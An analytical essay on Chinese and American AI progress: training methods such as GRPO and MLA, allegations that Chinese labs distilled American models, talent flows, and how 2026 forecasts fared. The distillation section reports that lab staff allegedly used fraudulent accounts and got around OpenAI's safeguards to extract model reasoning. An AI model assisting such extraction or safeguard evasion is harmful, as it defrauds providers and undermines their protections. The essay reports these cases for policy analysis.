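GRPO is a good test of whether such methods are new. In reinforcement learning, the training program needs to know whether an answer was better than expected, because a correct answer to an easy problem teaches the model little. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the reward. That network is often as large as the model itself. DeepSeek got rid of it. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each reward with the group's average:

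Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Aᵢ, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

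GRPO is a refinement of PPO. It keeps most of PPO, including the limit on how much the model can change in one step, and researchers had already used the average of several attempts as a baseline. But it removes one of the two networks that PPO has to train, which makes it very useful for a company short of chips.

MLA is more original. A Transformer has many attention "heads", each of which stores its own key and value for every token. DeepSeek's V2 model has 128 heads that use 128 numbers for each key and each value, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 576 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct each head's key and value. Google's earlier method saved even more memory by making all the heads share one key and one value, but this tended to make models worse. DeepSeek reported that MLA performed better than ordinary attention.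 Even so, MLA is an improvement to the Transformer, which Google invented.

Moonshot made Muon, an optimiser developed elsewhere, work on a much larger scale. An optimiser is the rule a training program uses to adjust a model's parameters. Yang Zhilin told the summit that Muon let Moonshot's models learn twice as much from each token. Training became unstable at large sizes, so Moonshot added QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys when attention scores grow too large. This kept training stable for Kimi K2.

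Like Kimi Linear, all three methods mainly save compute. The list may be unfair to both countries, because closed American labs rarely describe their methods. OpenAI or Anthropic may use DeepSeek's ideas without saying so, or may have found some of them earlier and kept them secret.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. During training, reinforcement learning rewards lines of reasoning that end in a correct result. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and gives a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

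Yao described a pattern in which Chinese researchers move quickly once someone has shown that something is possible. Epoch AI compares it to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first one did. The pattern isn't unique to China. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

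But R1 was more than a copy. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in a paper on mathematics seven months before o1 came out, so it was already working on the problem. Although OpenAI succeeded first, DeepSeek's detailed account of R1 was the first public explanation of how to do it. It showed that a pretrained model could learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning alone, without first being trained on worked examples.

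Li credited OpenAI with both of the paradigms the panel discussed, pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining was established before most of today's Chinese labs existed, so they could realistically have competed only on reinforcement learning. If they had a 30% chance of developing it first, they would still have failed 70% of the time. One result is therefore too small a sample to distinguish Lin's 20% forecast from a considerably more hopeful one.

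Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute might encourage labs to take risks. A failed training run costs a large lab many times more than a small one, so the large lab may keep to proven methods. DeepSeek's willingness to try unusual designs fits this idea better than it fits Yao's general complaint about caution. Overall, though, Epoch AI agrees with Lin Junyang that labs with more compute will probably find more new methods. It credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training.

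### Distillation and the accusations

American companies and officials say that Chinese labs have caught up much of the way by distilling American models. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers described in 2015, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "river" a 60% chance and "stream" 30%, the student learns both numbers, while the teacher's finished text shows only one word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the text, which Interconnects more accurately describes as training on synthetic data.

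A strong model can also grade answers. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had used its models for this and to filter training data, and had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of alleged distillation by Chinese labs. In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude. It says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think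 tank, collects the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax. The table applies the same range to all four companies.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
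| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

Even Alibaba's total is a tiny fraction of the 30 trillion tokens on which Zhipu pretrained GLM-5.3-Flash. But labs use such data mostly in the later stages of training, where small amounts have a large effect. Lambert's team had 20 billion tokens of comparable data for Olmo 3, an American open model. He thinks that MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to improve their models noticeably, and that DeepSeek's share was negligible.

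Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named StepFun and Zhipu as well as those four companies, and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. It listed dozens of American models that the companies had allegedly used, but gave little evidence for the claim about strategy.

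The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Part of that list cannot be right as written, because DeepSeek had released both R1 and V3 by January 2025 and GPT-5 did not come out until August. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but they did not say so.

*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, but complains that competitors used false accounts and broke its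 terms of service.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have set a world record, since only 15 days separated the releases of Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

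Fable 5 had first come out in June, so Moonshot had somewhat longer than Xia said, but it must still have done most of its work on K3 before then. It could have used Fable 5 in the final stages. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged some 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, and at 10,000 tokens per exchange, a lab could collect 4 billion tokens in less than a day. The dates therefore make it very unlikely that Fable 5 explains most of K3's ability, but the accusation against Moonshot could still be true.

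### What the House committees found

On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of two U.S. House committees released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). One of the report's five findings is that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In the foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen write that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence to close the gap".

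The committees collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies can explain why they chose Chinese models but are less likely to know how Chinese labs trained them. The foreword relies on federal investigations for the claim about stolen capabilities. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories among the report's sources, so the finding is not independent of the September advisory. The classified material may be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

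Anthropic has given more specific public evidence. It says it identified the labs from network addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it has not published the underlying records, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. Users have also seen a DeepSeek model call itself ChatGPT. That is weak evidence of distillation, because a model could learn to do this from the many ChatGPT conversations on the internet.

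It is quite likely that several Chinese labs trained on American models' outputs without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic both say they detected it. How much the labs gained is far less certain. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, an essay from June 2026, argues that frontier models' outputs help a new model start reasoning, but that Chinese labs would not suffer greatly without them. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that the gap between the two countries' models would be bigger without distillation. Kyle Chan told Congress that distillation did not fully explain Chinese progress, and that American researchers recognised the innovations in Chinese labs' papers.

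Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several times over. If "several" means three, distillation is worth about four months of progress at the frontier, according to the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. Without it, K3's lag on Epoch's index would have been about nine months instead of around five. Distillation would then have been a large benefit to Moonshot, but Moonshot would still have done most of the work itself.

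The House report also contains some evidence against its own finding. The chairmen cite an unnamed American developer's report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Zhipu probably had little chance to train on its outputs. Zhipu's model may have learned programming from public American models, which would also have made it better at hacking, but it is unlikely to have copied all of its hacking ability directly.

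### How far imitation can take a lab

Imitation helps a lab catch up, but it is hard to overtake the leader that way. A model trained on another model's outputs usually ends up somewhat worse than the original. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the new model scored 62.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while R1 scored 71.5%. Smaller distilled models did worse. A lab that wants to copy a new model also has to wait for its release, and Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes about three months. American labs keep improving their models in the meantime.

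Reinforcement learning further limits how much a lab can gain from imitation. A model improves by producing its own attempts and learning which of them work. Another model's attempts cannot replace these because they contain different mistakes. Lambert points out that producing the attempts takes most of the compute in this kind of training. A Chinese lab can start from Claude's answers, but it still needs its own chips and training environments to improve beyond them.

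A student model can still sometimes outperform its teacher. Lambert believes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. A lab can also distill programming ability from one model and image recognition from another, and end up with a better all-round model than either, but it can't distill an ability that no teacher model has.

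Labs also differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent start-ups. Companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, by contrast, have plenty of data from their own products. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now good enough to act as teachers, so Chinese labs could also distill one another's models.

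American labs learn from these models too. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot had released K2.5 openly.

### Where researchers train and work

China has plenty of people who can do original research. A Stanford analysis found that more than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work, Ostrovsky reports. China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, by a count of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Many of them move to America, but the share of top researchers working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. These figures are several years old and don't cover movement since DeepSeek became famous.

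Pay is one reason for Chinese researchers to leave for American labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there.

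Wang says researchers also go to the United States for its compute and to work with other talented people. A chip shortage can therefore harm Chinese research both by limiting experiments and by driving away people who would have designed them. Researchers with ambitious ideas that need a lot of compute are the most likely to leave for this reason, and they include some of the risk-takers Yao wanted.

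Labs in China compete for the same researchers. David Lin describes companies offering millions to researchers at rival firms instead of training new ones. This spreads good ideas quickly, but it makes a discovery less valuable to the lab that paid for it, because the researcher who made it may soon work for a competitor.

Yao and Yonglong Tian both moved from OpenAI to Tencent. Chinese companies can offer senior jobs like theirs even when they can't match American salaries or supplies of chips. American policy may also help them, because a new $100,000 fee on visas for skilled foreign workers gives American employers a reason to hire fewer researchers from China.

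## What the speakers expected of AI in 2026 and what happened

The panel mostly discussed technology rather than the contest with the United States, and the speakers made several forecasts for 2026. Tang Jie made the boldest, that a new paradigm would "definitely emerge" that year. The best-documented gains of 2026 came from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the two paradigms the panel already knew, and from models that help with AI research. American labs produced most of these gains.

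| Forecast | Speaker | Outcome by December 2026 | Main source of the advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new paradigm would emerge in 2026 | Tang | Untestable without an agreed definition | |
| Weak returns from scaling would push labs towards efficiency | Tang | Partly borne out | Both countries |
| AI for science might have an "explosive" year | Tang | Borne out, most clearly in mathematics | United States |
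| Self-improvement had begun and would be gradual | Yao | Borne out, though its effect is in dispute | United States |
| OpenAI was the likeliest leader of a new paradigm in 2027 | Yao | Untestable until 2027 | |
| Humanlike memory was at least a year away | Lin | Untestable without an agreed measure | |
| Reinforcement learning was at an early stage | Lin | Borne out for work that a computer can check | Mainly the United States |
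| Token efficiency and long context would improve agents | Yang Zhilin | Partly borne out | Both countries |
| Agents would do one to two weeks of human work | Reported by Li | Partly borne out | Mainly the United States |
| Pretraining had delivered most of its gains | Reported by Li | Not borne out | United States |

### Intelligence efficiency

Making models bigger lowers Tang's "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability per unit of investment. In the equation Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, ability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability. Moving from a $100 million training run to a $1 billion run costs an extra $900 million. Moving from there to a $10 billion run costs an extra $9 billion for the same gain, so it is a tenth as efficient.

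Tang's example of training data is similar. If ability rises with the logarithm of the data, going from 30 terabytes to 100 adds only about 10% more ability than going from 10 to 30, but takes 3.5 times as much extra data. In ChinaTalk's translation, Tang called scaling the "dumbest way" to raise the limit of a model's intelligence, though he accepted that it works. He also thought it wasteful to retrain a base model and then repeat its reinforcement learning for every new advance.

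He expected innovation because it tends to come when people have invested heavily in something and efficiency becomes the bottleneck. This explains why labs would look for better methods, but not why they would find one in 2026. Companies can also keep scaling despite falling returns. If customers pay much more for a slightly better model, as in Yao Shunyu's example of the employee with ten tasks a day, an inefficient improvement can still be profitable.

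### Pretraining sped up

Li Guangmi introduced the discussion of new paradigms with a common estimate that pretraining had already delivered 70% to 80% of its potential gains. Figures that OpenAI published in November suggest that a great deal remained. They concern pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, e^loss, would be 2, meaning that it was as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

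OpenAI measured 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in six months of 2026 than in the previous three years. The six-month drop raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 8%.

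The cause is less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would explain the long flat stretch and mean that the recent pace is temporary. The test code set is also small, and Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact.

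Broader measures show no such jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of December 5 on why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while Epoch AI's capabilities index and a second index, MCI, stayed on theirs. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could then predict text much better but gain less from thinking at length.

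Tang was partly right about efficiency. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models needed less than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that better methods, not just larger runs, produced much of the progress. Chinese labs also made their models cheaper to train and run. But OpenAI's figures do not show how much its intelligence efficiency rose, because a loss curve combines the effects of better methods and more compute.

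### Tang and Lin on reinforcement learning

Tang thought that further aggressive reinforcement learning "still has returns, but not that much". Lin Junyang was more hopeful. In Geopolitechs' version, he said that reinforcement learning was still in its early days and that labs had not yet fully scaled up the compute they put into it.

The evidence favours Lin. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to reasoning models, which labs train with reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If both scores are on Epoch AI's scale, the 22-point gap equals more than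 a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

Both models came out before the summit, so they show how powerful reinforcement learning is, but not how much more labs could gain from it. Anthropic provided better evidence on that point in December when, as Lorica reports, it warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning. This would not be a concern if there were little more to gain.

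Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. An article in *MIT Technology Review*, summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

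### Memory and continual learning

Tang named continual learning, memory and multimodal models as possible sources of the new paradigm. A developer can give a finished model a kind of memory by keeping old conversations in its input or by saving notes for it to look up. Continual learning changes the model's parameters, which is difficult because training on new material can damage what the model learned earlier.

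Yao argued that a form of Tang's new paradigm already existed. His example was the programming tool Cursor, whose developer retrained its model every few hours on users' latest data. This would not count if the model must decide for itself what to learn, because the company still runs the training. Yao saw the problem and asked whether the proof should be a profitable trading system, a solved scientific question or something else. Without an answer, nobody can say whether the paradigm arrived. The best-documented gains of 2026 came from existing methods, so they do not meet a strict definition. If the definition is loose enough to include models helping to build their successors, the paradigm had probably begun before Tang spoke.

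Lin's forecast about memory is similarly hard to check. Lin said existing memory systems merely recalled past events, and that a model that kept using someone's name did not seem very smart. The goal was a memory like an old friend's, which Lin thought was at least a year away. Lin also observed that recommendation systems could measure their success by clicks and purchases, whereas AI had no single equivalent. Two users could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached that goal.

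Yang Zhilin talked more about research priorities than forecasts. He wanted models to learn more from each token and handle longer inputs, and he expected the two together to produce better agents. He argued that Transformers beat LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, mainly on long inputs, where Transformers have much lower loss.

Chinese labs made good progress on long inputs. Tencent's Hy4 accepts a million tokens, and Zhipu found ways to serve inputs of that length on Chinese chips. But accepting longer inputs does not necessarily improve a model's memory. Lin told the panel that longer context often made models "dumber", and Yang Qiang had found in early experiments that too much memory could interfere with reasoning.

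### Models that help with AI research

Yao expected self-improvement to be "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap". By September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had an automated "research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

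Lin suggested that automated AI researchers might not need much self-learning, because model training could become standardised. That looks right so far, since agents have become useful in research without a breakthrough in continual learning.

How much AI systems speed up AI progress is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the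 evidence METR found most informative.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. Anthropic may just have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI would probably have sped up a second time. OpenAI's pretraining loss did fall faster in 2026, but the broader indexes show no second speedup.

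Researchers' own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity are also unreliable. In a July report, METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of about fourfold in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview and about twofold in its own work. It notes that both sources advise great caution. Even a real fourfold gain in a researcher's productivity would not make progress four times as fast if experiments had to wait for chips.

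*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments, a skill that Tang's efficiency argument depends on. Sherburn gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the scores. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100 or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn compared the models' results with the best attempt on each task by one of 24 human experts.

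Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so they needed fewer experiments to reach a given result. But their final results improved much more slowly and showed no similar acceleration.

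Models are worse at choosing what to study. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test is harsh because it counts a good idea as a failure if nobody pursued it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) avoided that problem by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

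### A week or two of work

According to Li, agents in January could work in the background for three to five hours and do what would take a person one or two days. Many researchers expected them to be able to do one or two weeks of human work in 2026. METR measures something similar, the time horizon. It records how long human experts take to do each task, then fits a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

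Li's starting point was already generous by this measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in January. Cotra had expected horizons to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, though the true figure could have been anywhere from five to 66. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR added longer tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

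If the horizon doubled every four months from five hours in November 2025, it would have reached 40 hours, or one working week, a year later. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the doubling time reliable, but calculated that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The extrapolated 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

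Yang Qiang told the panel that errors compound when agents work in a chain. Assuming a constant risk of failure, a model that succeeds at half of all five-hour tasks gets through each hour about 87% of the time. To succeed at half of all 40-hour tasks, it must get through each hour about 98% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore let a model complete much longer tasks. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an OpenAI researcher thought AI progress felt sudden because models had become reliable enough to be useful. Lin had similarly said in January that technical progress was linear but people experienced it intensely.

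Agents do worse on ordinary work inside AI companies. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference systems. These figures are compatible with the intern's multi-day successes, because an agent can finish some long tasks while failing many short ones.

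*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal results with estimates based on METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. One possible reason, which Naam discusses, is that some of the internal tasks were impossible. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that its human times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project. Agents can therefore probably do some well-defined jobs that would take a person a week, but they cannot yet reliably do everything an employee does in a week.

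The leading agents in these studies were American. On October 6, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led an index of real-world tasks from Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* with 69%. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, scored 55%.

### Mathematics and laboratory science

Tang's hope for AI in science was one of his more successful forecasts. gw mentions the model that solved "NS" while discussing OpenAI's loss figures. This is evidently the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. gw guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased one with the same pretraining. In October, Vals AI reported that agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 had found two candidates for magnetic semiconductors that work at room temperature. Both results came from American models.

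At the summit, Lin said that even AlphaFold had not directly transformed drug development, because researchers still had to run physical experiments. That limit still applies to the second kind of result. A mathematician can check a proof on paper or by computer, but someone has to make a candidate material and measure its properties. Lin expected AI-directed robots to speed up this work and the more interesting results to come over three to five years.

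### Who gains from greater efficiency

Tang's argument gave labs with few chips a reason for hope. If the next advance came from a better idea rather than a larger training run, a Chinese company or a university might find it first. Efficiency did matter more in 2026, but the companies with the most compute made many of the gains, so the year's events give that hope only limited support.

Labs with more chips can adopt an efficient method too, unless its inventor keeps it secret. Models that choose experiments well could even widen the gap. In *TasteVal*, efficiency doubled every three months. As an illustration, if Chinese models followed the same trend six months behind, American labs would get four times as much from each experiment, and a tenfold advantage in research compute would have the effect of a fortyfold one. With the slowest and fastest doubling times that Sherburn considers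 plausible, the fourfold figure would range from about 2.3 to 11.5. The calculation also assumes that each lab leaves the design of experiments to its own models.

Using agents for research is expensive too. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers each used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that rate, Zhipu's entire research and development budget for the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 76 people's agents. Zhipu can run its own cheaper models, but that uses chips its researchers also need for experiments.

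A paradigm based on continual learning could be more favourable to China. If models learned mainly from use, a company such as Tencent, with its huge audience and 100,000 employees, might need fewer large training runs. It would still need enough chips to serve its users and keep updating the model. American companies also have large audiences, so China would gain an advantage only if its labs learned more from each user or found the method first. Yao still thought a new paradigm was most likely to begin at OpenAI. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.
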